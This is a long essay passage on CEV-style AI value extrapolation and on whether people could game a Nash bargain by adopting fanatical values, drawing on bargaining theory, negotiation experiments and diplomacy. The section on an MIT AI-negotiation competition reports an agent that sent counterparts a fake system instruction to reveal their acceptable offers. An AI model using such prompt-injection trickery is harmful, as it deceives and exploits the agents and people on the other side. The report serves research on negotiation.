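One person's reflection could have the same weakness. Suppose Ana gains self-knowledge first, while she can still remember being content with half the land. She may drop her hatred and then use her improved self-control to avoid slipping back. If she gains self-control first, while she is still a zealot, she may use it to resist changing her mind about whatever she learns next. The two versions of Ana could end up with different values despite having the same facts, arguments and abilities. Nobody knows whether human minds would behave like this. Modest improvements might lead to similar values in any order, while more extreme ones might not.

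A commitment can also include a refusal to reconsider it. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum essay, quotes Yudkowsky's original formula, which is based on what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Ana wishes she were firmer, so this change could make her hate compromise even more. Under the formula, our wishes should also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Ana might agree to hear facts about wildlife but no arguments for moderation, which she regards as temptation.

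If the AI respects this refusal, anyone seeking an advantage can protect their commitment by adding a similar refusal. If the AI overrides it, the AI is no longer extrapolating Ana's values as she wishes. For factual questions, the AI can avoid some of this difficulty by working out what Ana would want if she knew that half the land was enough, even if the real Ana would never read the survey. This would not remove a hatred that doesn't depend on the survey.

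It is hard to find a principle that lets good people refuse to change their values but doesn't let zealots do the same. Kavka discusses one candidate, that people should never reduce their own virtue. This would have stopped a scrupulous Ana from joining the movement, because she would have seen joining as a corruption. But once converted, she would see leaving as a corruption too, so the same principle would keep her in the movement.

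### Deleting strategic concerns

In Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky proposes an explicit remedy for strategic reasoning by extrapolated people, but for a different problem. He considers the possibility that most of humanity, even on reflection, would approve of creating and enslaving artificial people. The people who contributed to the AI project might then want a check on the result.

The AI would first extrapolate everyone's values. It would then extrapolate only the contributors' values and let the extrapolated contributors accept or reject that first result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any decision processes that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors would vote on this fallback too, and if they rejected it, the AI would shut down safely.

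The extrapolated people might anticipate the check and scale back their wishes to pass it. So if any of them worries about being checked, the AI is to extrapolate that person as though they didn't. Otherwise the check could have what the entry calls a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, on the extrapolation and on the actual future. The AI would also remove the contributors' strategic thoughts about whether the fallback might suit them better. Contributors are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible in itself.

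An AI could try to delete concerns about a value bargain in the same way. This would probably work on an idealized Ana who wants land in the ordinary way and keeps her hatred only for the advantage it gives her in the bargain. If she never thinks of the bargain, she has no reason to keep the hatred. Moderate people would also have no reason to adopt more extreme values during extrapolation, and no one could start reasoning updatelessly about the bargain.

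If Ana's hatred has become an end in itself, deleting every thought of the AI from her mind would not remove it. She would still rather have no deal than half the land. To remove the hatred, the AI would have to work out what she would value if she had never expected a bargain, which means filtering values by their history. A commenter in Armstrong's thread who wanted to negate strategic influences noticed that this relies on somebody having expected a benefit, and it isn't obvious whose expectation or whose benefit should count. For example, Ana's daughter may have expected nothing even though the movement's founders expected a great deal.

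A bargain is also harder to separate from the rest of a person's thinking than a check is. People can think about slavery, art or friendship without considering a vote at the end of the process, but Ana can't think properly about dividing the land without considering what Ben needs and what he would do if she took more. Perhaps she is content with half because taking more would start a feud. If the AI deletes that thought as strategic, her wishes become more demanding. If it keeps the thought because she cares about peace, it needs a way to tell caring about peace from seeking an advantage.

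The instruction to the contributors suggests a narrower test. The AI could present the equal split to the idealized Ana as settled, with nobody left to bargain with, and ask whether she would rather that neither of them got any land. If she said no, her objection to half the land was only a bargaining position. This test would catch someone who was still bargaining for advantage, but it would miss a true convert, who would say yes.

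### What is left of Ana's own view

Suppose the AI could find the hatred and remove it. Ana may by then have spent thirty years in the movement, met her friends there and come to love a valley that it protects. MacIntosh points out that preferences are connected, so changing one can mean changing many. He doesn't think this makes a change irrational, or even necessarily difficult. When someone learns it will rain, their beliefs about umbrellas and wet streets change together. But the AI would have to decide which of Ana's attachments belonged to the strategy, and she might never have seen the valley if she hadn't wanted more land than Ben.

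There may also be no earlier view to restore. Ana knew she wanted land before she joined the movement, but someone who joined at fifteen may have had no settled opinion on the matter. The AI would have to construct the adult they would have become without the movement and let that adult bargain instead. The real person might reasonably object to being represented by someone they don't recognize as themselves.

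A test that kept only values with no strategic origin would be too strict for almost anyone. A pianist whose parents paid her to practice may love music just as much when she remembers the money. People pick up manners, ambitions and loyalties because these help them get on with others, and many people would keep them on reflection.

### What would settle the question

Some of the disagreement is about what extrapolation means. No one can check whether reflection would undo Ana's change without specifying whether her idealized self knows about the bargain, in what order it gains knowledge and self-control, and what it may refuse to consider. Even a crude model with two possible sets of values for Ana and explicit rules for moving between them would show which of these choices matter.

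Experiments could test the psychological part. Researchers might pay people to argue for a cause until some of them sincerely supported it, and then remind half of these converts how their support began. If the argument from self-knowledge is right, the reminder should weaken their support. If MacIntosh's account fits them better, the reminder should make little difference, even after the payments have ended. People who still supported the cause for advantage would continue while more money was available and stop when it ran out. Researchers could also give people the same facts and arguments in different orders to see whether they ended up with the same views. A few weeks of mild persuasion would be weak evidence about a lifelong conviction, and even weaker evidence about an idealized mind.

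No experiment could show whether the designers should put Ana's old values or her new ones into the formula. Ana gets half the land under her old values and 60% under her new ones. The extra land comes out of Ben's share, so he has a stake in the designers' choice.

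## Whether people can take on extreme values on purpose, and who gains if they do

If an AI gives weight to Ana's new values, Ben loses land. Whether Ana gains depends on whose benefit counts, the person who decides to become a fanatic or the fanatic who later receives the settlement. A commenter raised this question in the thread on *CEV-inspired models*. The two want different things, so a conversion could please one and appall the other.

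### Better off by whose values?

Suppose Ana and Ben share a village square for 30 evenings a month. Ana wants quiet evenings and Ben wants concerts. A few quiet evenings satisfy Ana fairly well, so suppose she has square-root utility, while Ben's is linear. The Nash solution then gives her 10 evenings, a third of the month, as in the earlier budget example. If she becomes a fanatic, for whom the last quiet evening matters as much as the first, she gets 15, half the month.

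As a percentage of what a whole month of quiet would be worth to her, these results come to:

| | 10 quiet evenings | 15 quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana's old values | 58% | 71% |
| By Ana's new values | 33% | 50% |

By either set of values, 15 evenings are better than 10. But the old Ana was 58% of the way to everything she wanted, and the new Ana is only halfway there. She has more quiet, and she minds the remaining concerts more. (Utility functions have no common unit, so this doesn't prove that she is less happy.)

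Fanaticism would be a poor strategy if only the new values counted. Ana would do much better by learning to love concerts, because she and Ben could then both have everything they wanted. MacIntosh distinguishes his theory from Stoicism on the grounds that Stoics yield to what they can't alter, whereas his advice is to "change the world by changing your values". That advice makes sense only if the earlier values set the goal. So the people with a motive to game the AI are those who judge the result by their present values.

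That present self should also consider the harm of living as a fanatic. The AI may be decades away, and in the meantime Ana might quarrel with her neighbors and lose the friends who play in the band. In *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) study buyers and sellers who become attached to their side of a deal while haggling. They distinguish "wealth", the gain by a person's ordinary valuation, from "happiness", the gain as the person feels it while bargaining. In their model the attachment fades after the sale, so a tough seller can enjoy the money with her ordinary tastes, whereas Ana would still be a fanatic after the bargaining ended.

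### An old cause or a new one

Ana at least gets quiet, which she wanted all along. But exaggerating her own cause can still backfire if the bargain covers other things she cares about. In an earlier example, Clara became fanatical about a laboratory site, and the AI gave her the site in exchange for all the ordinary goods, a trade her old self would have regretted.

Adopting a cause unrelated to one's current values is usually worse. If Ana developed a passion for giant statues, the AI would offer her statues. She might be delighted, but she would have gained nothing that she valued before.

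The exception is a wish that others will give her money not to fulfil. When Ana came to want Ben in hell, she won the whole budget and nobody went to hell. But that result depended on her still valuing the budget at 0.9, on a scale where Ben's hell was worth 1. Suppose her hatred grows until the whole budget is worth only 0.4 to her. Random dictatorship gives her an even chance of getting the hell, which is worth 0.5, so the budget alone is no longer enough to make her give up that chance. The Nash solution now includes about a one-in-three chance of hell for Ben. If Ana had cultivated the hatred only to get more money, her earlier self would presumably be horrified by this outcome, and people who cultivate a hatred can't easily stop at the profitable amount.

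### Whether anyone can decide to care

Suppose someone offers Ana a million dollars to find concerts unbearable by Friday. She could complain about them and wear earplugs, but she probably couldn't make herself find them unbearable. The money gives her a reason to have the feeling without giving her any evidence that concerts are bad.

MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person wouldn't have this difficulty. He thinks a rational person who sees that they would benefit from having a preference acquires it as spontaneously as someone who sees good evidence for a claim believes it. Actual people don't seem to do this. Plenty of smokers know they would be better off disliking cigarettes but still like them.

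His more modest answer is that even if nobody can adopt a basic preference directly, a person can arrange the conditioning that produces one, much as someone might come to like the sound of a dinner bell for its own sake after hearing it before enough meals. In his view people can be "conditioned into almost anything", though it may be costly.

The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about both the problem and some ways around it. His main image in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. This self-binding restricted what Ulysses could do but didn't change what he wanted. It would be little use against an AI that bargains using people's utilities, because the AI would see that he still longed to reach the Sirens.

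In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster describes states that people can't produce by aiming at them. An insomniac who tries hard to sleep stays awake, and someone who tries to be spontaneous fails. He also examined Pascal's advice that people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't should go to Mass and act like believers until belief came. Elster thought a plan to acquire a belief could succeed only if the person also forgot the plan. Values may not require such forgetting, as with the love of music in the pianist whose parents paid her to practice. But if a strategic value did depend on forgetting its origin, extrapolation would probably reveal that origin.

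In *Sour Grapes*, named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Elster argued that people who expect to get little often come to want less, without intending to. Under the Nash formula, this drift would reduce their share. It runs in the opposite direction to strategic extremism and may well be more common.

### Coming to believe one's own side

People talk themselves into beliefs that favor the side they have to defend. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 1995 by having pairs negotiate a settlement to a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same testimony. When people learned which side they were on before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned afterwards. Knowing their side evidently changed how people read the evidence.

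This happens in ordinary life too. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a finding that husbands and wives each overestimate how much of the cooking, cleaning and childcare they do. The economists Gächter and Riedl measured what bargainers felt entitled to and found that these feelings influenced opening offers, concessions and whether people agreed at all, regardless of who had the legal right. People can also become attached to something during the talks, and *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* attributes many missed deals to this.

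Arguing for a position can also move people's beliefs towards it. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign the sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in it. Neither an hour of hearing both sides nor larger rewards for accuracy undid this.

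A person who spends years arguing for a cause to gain an advantage might come to believe in it. People certainly do misstate their values when bargaining, and *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that they keep doing so even under rules where honesty is always their best strategy.

Most of this evidence, however, concerns beliefs about facts and fairness, which extrapolation is supposed to correct. A natural experiment that comes closer to values began in 1969, when the United States used a lottery of birthdays to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) compared men with low and high lottery numbers. Those with low numbers, who were more likely to be called up, became more opposed to the war and more liberal. The lottery had given them a personal interest in opposing the war, and traces of its effect on their politics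 remained in the 1990s. But turning against the war didn't improve any one man's chances of staying home, so this wasn't a strategy.

### Upbringing and movements

Someone else can do the conditioning, as with Ana's daughter, who grew up in the movement. Movements can condition adults too, by promoting the most zealous members and treating moderate ones as traitors. Members then have a reason to become more zealous, even if they have never heard of a bargain run by an AI.

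This changes who benefits. A founder who wants a bit more quiet can raise a thousand fanatics while staying fairly relaxed himself. If their fanaticism wins him 15 quiet evenings instead of 10, he gains by his own unchanged values, while they get into quarrels and lose friends because of it. Whether they also gain depends on whether they are judged by their old values or their new ones, and someone raised in the movement never had old values to judge by.

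### Choosing a tougher delegate

A person can also gain from extreme values by having someone who already holds them bargain on their behalf. If the AI bargained with representatives, Ana could send a friend who minds every concert equally. The Nash solution would give the friend 15 quiet evenings, and Ana would enjoy them while keeping her own easily satisfied tastes.

Economists call this strategic delegation. In a well-known model by Fershtman and Judd (1987), the owners of two competing firms choose how to pay their managers. An owner who rewards sales as well as profit gets a manager who produces aggressively, and the rival firm responds by producing less. In the simplest version, if each firm earns 100 when both managers pursue profit alone, an owner who alone rewards sales can raise her firm's profit to 112.5 and cut the rival's to about 56. If both owners reward sales, each firm earns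 72.

An aggressive manager helps the owner only if the other firm can see the manager's incentives, since otherwise it has no reason to back off. The firms also have to compete by setting quantities. If they set prices instead, each owner does better with a manager who cares less about sales.

If the AI read every person's mind directly, Ana couldn't send anyone. Delegation would matter more if the bargain were among nations, churches or elected representatives. Leaders who can't compromise because their public won't let them are a related case. Parents who choose a strict school for their child are a little like the owner choosing a manager, although the child then has to live with the values.

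### Selection over generations

Tough values could spread even if nobody adopts them on purpose. The model in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* begins with a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item. Each privately knows their own value for the item, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They submit sealed prices and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Because each holds out for a better price, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, which happens 28% of the time.

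A tough seller sincerely feels that the item is worth more than she would think away from the table, and a tough buyer feels that it is worth less. Each side knows how tough the other is and adjusts to it. If a tough person's valuation shifts by 0.1, the average gains by ordinary valuations are:

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tough | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Only the seller is tough | 0.074 | 0.051 |
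| Both are tough | 0.054 | 0.054 |

Each side does better by being tough, whatever the other does. But when both are tough, they trade only 18% of the time, and both end up worse off than if neither had been tough. Judged by how they feel while bargaining, each gains only 0.036.

Heifetz and colleagues assume that attitudes that earn more become more common, because successful people have more influence or because others copy them. Under a range of bargaining rules that give people a fair chance of striking even modestly profitable deals, the population settles at one level of toughness, 0.1 in this example, because a tougher seller would lose too many sales. Heifetz and Segev, who set out the underlying theory in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, also conclude that people end up moderately tough, so selection of this kind wouldn't produce fanatics.

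*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) explains why a small bias can benefit the person who holds it. A seller who aims slightly too high loses almost nothing directly, because a price near the best one earns nearly as much. But buyers who see her bias change their own offers, which can affect her profit substantially. According to a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), some degree of nearly any bias benefits its holder in almost every game. Whether the beneficial bias makes people tougher or softer depends on how the other side reacts.

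*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that in one game where two people make demands on a common pot, toughness survives selection and can destroy almost all of the gains. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can see that the other person is committed to rejecting low offers. An AI that could read minds would make such commitments visible.

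Other models give more hopeful results. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019), people sometimes observe each other's preferences and sometimes deceive each other about them, and essentially only efficient outcomes can last. One likely reason is that the toughness model allows only one kind of bias. If people could have any preferences and recognize each other's, those who were tough with outsiders and easy on their own kind might do better than those who were tough with everyone. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) adds that such models are incomplete if they ignore how people choose whom to deal with. A notoriously hard bargainer may find no one willing to trade. In an AI's bargain over everyone's values, though, nobody could leave to find a nicer partner.

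Even so, there may be some pull towards an even split. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, being tougher wins a larger share but makes the talks more likely to break down. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough.

A more basic problem is that selection works through repetition. Sellers haggle again and again, and others copy the successful ones. If an AI settled the future in a single bargain, there would be no later rounds in which people could use what they had learned about which values its formula favored. Toughness that had worked in markets could carry over, but it would only by luck be the kind that the Nash formula favors. People who wanted leverage would therefore have to predict the formula's effects before the bargain.

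People might be more interested in adopting extreme values when the stakes are larger. Heifetz and colleagues find that if an outside party rewards people for reaching a deal, they become tougher because there is more to bargain over. In their example, a reward of a third of a unit to each side raises the equilibrium level of toughness from 0.1 to 0.17.

### One person among billions

How much a single convert could gain depends on whether the AI is dividing resources or choosing one future for everybody.

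If the AI divides resources by the Nash formula, the gain from adopting extreme values hardly depends on how many people there are. Each person's share is proportional to the exponent of their utility function. Suppose eight billion people all have square-root utility and so get equal shares. If one of them switches to linear utility, she gets almost twice as much, which is 41% better by her old values.

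People who are very easily satisfied could gain far more resources but would care less about them. In the earlier example of humans who would be 90% satisfied with a tiny fraction of everything, the exponent was about 0.011. If everyone were like that, a person who became insatiable by switching to linear utility would get about 91 times her previous share. By her old values, that would be only 5% better.

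When everyone has to live in the same future, one person has very little influence over the choice. Suppose eight billion people's range-normalized utilities decide the earlier choice between an orchard and a meadow. Alice can lower the orchard's total by 0.6 if she comes to see it as worthless. If the difference between the two totals is equally likely to be anything up to a billion in either direction, her conversion has about a one in three billion chance of changing the result. Even if the meadow were worth $2 million more to her than the orchard, her expected gain would be less than a tenth of a cent.

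If ten million people converted in the same way, they would have a 0.3% chance of changing the result, worth $6,000 to each of them. That could justify some effort, but each person's own conversion would still add only a fraction of a cent to their expected gain. An informal group of selfish people would therefore fall apart, because everyone would leave the converting to others.

Organized movements can get around this by giving people other reasons to convert, such as friends, jobs, status or a place in heaven. The remark in Armstrong's thread that bargaining favors the rich and powerful also applies here, though less directly. Even if an AI gave everyone an equal say, a rich person could pay for schools and broadcasts that shape what other people want.

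Where the AI chooses a common future, altruists have a much stronger motive to harden their values than selfish people do. If Alice thinks the meadow would be worth $1,000 more to every person on Earth, a one-in-three-billion chance of bringing it about has an expected value of about $2,400, so she could rationally put some effort into getting that chance.

### What evidence would settle it

Conscientious objectors would make a good test of whether people can acquire values because they need them. During the Vietnam War, American law exempted men who sincerely opposed all war, and draft boards questioned applicants about their beliefs. Men with low lottery numbers therefore had a strong reason to become pacifists, and bluffing was risky. Researchers could compare objectors who were pacifists before the lottery with those who became pacifists after drawing a low number. If the later converts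 still opposed wars decades afterwards, even wars that threatened nobody they knew, that would be evidence that people can acquire lasting values under an incentive. If most of them lost interest once the draft ended, the incentive had led them to argue for pacifism more than to believe in it.

To find out who gains, researchers would need to question people before and after they adopt extreme values. They could ask recruits to a demanding movement what they want from life when they join, then return years later to see how the recruits have fared by those original standards, including what they gave up. Founders might fare very differently from ordinary members.

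The incentives are easier to study in a laboratory. Experimenters could run the same bargaining formula many times, dividing resources in some sessions and choosing a common outcome in others, and let people pick a tougher or milder delegate. If people chose tougher delegates mainly when they could keep the winnings for themselves, lone opportunists would be a bigger concern than movements in a bargain over resources. If groups with leaders chose tougher delegates even when the outcome was common to all, organized movements would deserve more attention.

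## What negotiation experiments show about hard lines

A tougher delegate, or a tougher set of values, helps only if the other side concedes often enough to make up for the deals that fall through. Suppose Ana's friendly negotiations get her half of a budget 70% of the time and nothing when they fail. She averages 35% of the budget. If a hard line would get her 60% whenever there is a deal, she comes out ahead as long as more than about 58% of her negotiations succeed. Researchers have spent decades measuring how much people gain by being tough and, less often, how many deals they lose.

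### Hard and soft bargaining over a fixed sum

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as haggling over the price of a car. Hardliners opened with a high demand and made few, small concessions, while softliners asked for less or conceded more readily, sometimes by matching the other side's concessions. On average, hardliners won more money, but negotiations with softliners ended with better feelings. The result on feelings is based on only 30 measured effects, compared with 135 for the result on money.

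Hardliners gained most when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was a man, when the experimenters had told people to get as much as possible for themselves, and when the hardliners knew the range of deals both sides would accept. The trade-press report *Negotiation strategies* puts the number of participants at over 7,000 and says Hüffmeier thought dominance was probably easier to signal in person. Softliners did best when they matched the other side's concessions accurately. Soft bargaining didn't win when a breakdown was likely and expensive, though the researchers had expected it to win then too.

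That is evidence against the view that hard lines usually fail. But most negotiation research measures how good the agreements are, not whether people reach one. The studies that tested whether high demands and small concessions make talks break down were often small, and their results were mixed. If researchers count only completed deals, they will overestimate how well a hard line works. Ana's 60% would look like a success even if half her negotiations failed, which would bring her average down to 30%.

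A later meta-analysis, *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020), examined negotiators' goals instead of their tactics. It found that people with more difficult goals got more for themselves, both when the sum was fixed and when there were several issues to trade. Whether the goal was specific or vague did not affect their results.

Even a tough tone seems to help. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong and colleagues compared negotiators who wrote in a "warm and friendly" style with others who wrote in a "tough and firm" one. Everyone made the same first offer over a fixed sum, so only the style differed. The tough negotiators got better deals. According to a summary from HKUST (2020), a university in Hong Kong, the result held across four laboratory and field experiments.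 The friendly negotiators wrote longer and more polite messages, and the legal news site JD Supra reports that friendly buyers paid 15% more.

### Extreme opening offers

A high opening demand tends to raise the final price. Orr and Guthrie pooled the available studies in 2005 and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the first offer and the outcome. But Schweinsberg and colleagues found in 2012 that an extreme offer can also offend people enough that they break off the talks.

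The ultimatum game, in which both people get nothing if a proposal is rejected, shows how much a person can lose by taking a hard line. In *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), the economist Colin Camerer reports that people reject offers of less than 20% about half the time. Someone who tries to keep 80% would therefore average about 40%, less than they could expect from offering an equal split, which people hardly ever refuse. The game is a harsh test of hard lines because it allows no counteroffer.

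People may also leave a negotiation too readily when they have an alternative. In a test of the obstinate-type model, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) found that bargainers took their outside options more often than they should have, apparently because they cared about fairness.

### Real and feigned anger

In 2004 Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead had people negotiate with a computer program they believed was a person. Participants conceded more when the program's messages were angry than when they were happy or showed no emotion. In pooled results from 64 studies of emotion in negotiation, expressing negative emotions also generally won concessions, but it damaged trust.

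An angry message from a computer program gives little sign of whether the anger is real. Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, tested whether sincerity matters. In one of the experiments, as the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes it, undergraduates played the seller of a used car in a single round of bargaining. They thought they were on a video call with the buyer, but he was an actor whom the researchers had filmed making the same offer in three ways. He showed no emotion in one version, pretended to be angry in another, and worked himself into real anger for the third.

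Sellers who saw real anger thought the buyer was tough and asked for the lowest price of the three groups. Sellers who saw faked anger trusted him less and asked for more than those who saw no emotion. Faked anger also backfired in a face-to-face version of the experiment. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* adds that people had little interest in negotiating again with someone who faked anger.

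Psychologists call the pretence "surface acting" and the self-induced emotion "deep acting". Hideg and Van Kleef explain in *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* that deep acting changes what a person feels as well as what they show, and that people can reliably spot inauthentic displays. The actor who deep-acted made himself angry because the researchers asked him to, and his anger still worked on the sellers. This is a small-scale version of strategic adoption. The sellers responded to whether he was angry, not why he felt it, just as a mind-reading AI would if it ignored where people's values came from.

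A one-round sale cannot show how a tactic affects later dealings. Campagna, Mislin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, argue that feigned anger had seemed effective in earlier experiments because computer programs and actors expressed it. In their four studies, negotiators who feigned anger gained little from it. They also put at risk whether the deal would be carried out and any later dealings, and this disadvantage lasted.

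Real anger can also backfire in hidden ways. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef studied equally powerful negotiators. When an opponent got angry, negotiators openly made concessions, but they felt mistreated and secretly sabotaged the opponent. Recording only the agreed price would have made the anger look successful.

### Issues that people call sacred

People sometimes call an issue sacred, meaning that nothing could make up for conceding it. If that is true, they should refuse to trade it away whatever their bargaining position. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009), Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues tested this with 212 business students negotiating in pairs.

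One student in each pair represented a logging company that had bought the right to cut trees in four groves. The other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. They had to settle how many groves the company could harvest, whether it would clear-cut them or take only the most valuable trees, and how many educational facilities it would pay for. They negotiated once, and if they couldn't agree, the dispute would go to court.

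Before they met, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while others just wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. The researchers also varied the students' prospects in court. In some pairs, each side believed it had a 25% chance of losing, and in the rest, each believed it had a 75% chance.

| | Ordinary essay | Essay on principles |
|---|---|---|
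| Good prospects in court: talks that failed | 4% | 21% |
| Good prospects in court: combined value | 5.57 million | 5.20 million |
| Poor prospects in court: talks that failed | 8% | 0% |
| Poor prospects in court: combined value | 5.10 million | 5.48 million |

The combined value puts both sides' results on a common dollar scale and includes what they expected from court if the talks failed. Dwelling on principles led to more failures and a lower combined value among pairs with good prospects in court, but the differences among the other pairs were not statistically significant. The failure rates of 21% and 4% also represent only about five failed negotiations and one, respectively.

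The average deal was worth about 5.5 or 5.6 million in all four groups, not counting failed talks. So the essays affected whether people agreed but had little effect on the quality of their agreements. Walking away was a mistake because both sides could do better with a deal than in court. In one possible deal, the company would take only the most valuable trees from all four groves and pay for four educational facilities. It would make $2.2 million, and the tribe would lose 320 points on its own scale. Even with good prospects in court, the company expected only $1 million, and the tribe expected to lose 1,000 points.

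Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred" because people seem to refuse to trade on principle only when refusing wouldn't hurt them much. This was true even of the students with the strongest opinions on the environment, although a negotiation class may not include many real extremists.

A tribal representative who sincerely cared only about protecting sacred land might still concede one or two of the four groves if they expected to lose in court, because the company would then probably clear-cut all four. The sacredness may therefore not have been just a tactic. The experimenters also assigned the essays, so the students weren't choosing which issues to call sacred. To find out whether people call issues sacred to gain an advantage, researchers would have to let them label their own issues after learning how strong their position was.

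Real moral convictions may be harder to trade. Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) hypothesize in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* that such convictions make people bargain uncompromisingly. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes Israelis and Palestinians who became less willing to compromise when someone offered them money. Emotions can also work differently when the issue is moral. For example, showing sadness usually invites exploitation in ordinary bargaining, but that effect reverses over sacred issues.

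### Negotiations between AI agents

The owners in the delegation model chose aggressive managers to get a better result. People did something similar with AI agents in a 2025 competition at MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for the agents, which then negotiated with one another 180,098 times. Some negotiations were over the price of a table or a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. Others were over a rental or employment contract with several issues to trade. Each negotiation stood alone, and either agent could walk away. About 70% of the negotiations ended in a deal.

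The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and self-assertion). An agent can be both warm and dominant.

When the sum was fixed, dominant agents claimed more value, even counting failed negotiations. In the contract negotiations, they earned more per deal but lost enough deals that dominance made no significant difference to their overall earnings. Warm agents got slightly worse terms in their contracts but agreed to so many more that they earned more overall. They also claimed more value than cold agents when the sum was fixed, again counting failed negotiations.

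This seems to conflict with the finding by Jeong and colleagues that friendly buyers pay more. Part of the reason may be that warm agents in the competition didn't have to demand less. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport above everything else and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to claim any value at all.

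One of the agents that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list those offers, with an assurance that it wouldn't see the answers, and then held out for the best offer on the list. This fits the finding that human hardliners do best when they know which deals the other side would accept. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its counterparts.

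Participants could revise their instructions after seeing how their agents did in a preliminary round. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, instructions became less warm and more dominant on average. Subjects in the laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's model also made aggressive demands too often. People who expected an AI to bargain for them might make the same mistake and push their delegates or their own values further than would help.

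These results are correlations, because Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth or dominance at random. They also recruited partly from negotiation courses, which tend to teach people to build rapport. Perhaps the people who wrote warm instructions were better at writing instructions. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with cold treatment.

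### What would carry over to a bargain over values

An AI would probably settle a bargain over values only once, which removes several of the disadvantages that hardliners face in these studies. Nobody would have to work with Ana afterwards, so it wouldn't matter to her that Ben no longer trusted her. The AI would carry out the settlement, so he couldn't sabotage it either. But he might still retaliate beforehand by hardening his own values if he noticed Ana hardening hers over the years.

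Much of the remaining disadvantage of toughness comes from lost deals, and a calculated settlement would lose far fewer. Ruthless AI agents did badly because their counterparts left, and people refuse insulting offers even when refusing costs them money. Under the Nash solution, two people who both hate compromise enough can still end up with no deal, but nobody loses a deal by opening too high or being rude. The results for completed deals, where toughness does best, are therefore a closer guide to this kind of bargain than the overall results. If the AI instead simulated people or agents who argued and could walk out, the lost deals would matter again.

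In the logging experiment, each side in the pairs where principles caused trouble thought it had a 75% chance of winning the same case, so at least one was wrong. An AI could correct this by giving both sides the same accurate picture of what would happen if they failed to agree. It could also identify which issues were only pseudo-sacred. If the tribe's representative would rather lose one grove than risk losing four, the representative's utility function would reflect that, regardless of the passionate essay.

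Other conditions would favor hardliners. In a simulated bargain, both sides might know exactly which deals the other would accept, and hardliners do best when they know this. A bargain over the future would have many issues to trade, as the contracts did, but dominant agents still got better terms in the contracts they completed and failed to come out ahead only because they lost deals.

Softliners did best by answering each concession with one of about the same size. That isn't possible in a one-off calculation, where Ana couldn't offer a little, see whether Ben responded, and stop if he didn't. The AI would treat her willingness to compromise as fixed, and Ben could benefit from it without giving anything in return.

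## What diplomacy and political conflict show about hard lines

Governments and political movements hold hard lines for years, often sincerely, and suffer sanctions, lost elections and wars as a result, while students in a negotiation experiment can drop theirs when the session ends. Evidence from politics is messier than evidence from the laboratory, but it is closer to what might happen if whole populations hardened their values before a bargain.

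### Seeming mad

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the person who makes them. The madman theory holds that leaders can make such threats credible by seeming irrational. Schelling taught the logic with a story about two people chained together at the edge of a cliff. Both go free as soon as one gives in, and the one who holds out wins a prize. Neither would believe a threat to jump, but one of them can put pressure on the other by dancing closer to the edge, and seeming slightly unhinged helps.

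Daniel Ellsberg, another Cold War strategist, lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness" in 1959. According to History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, neither Ellsberg nor Schelling seems to have recommended madness as a policy, and Richard Nixon learned the idea from politicians. Nixon admired the Soviet leader Khrushchev for frightening people with his rashness, and he had been vice president under Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War.

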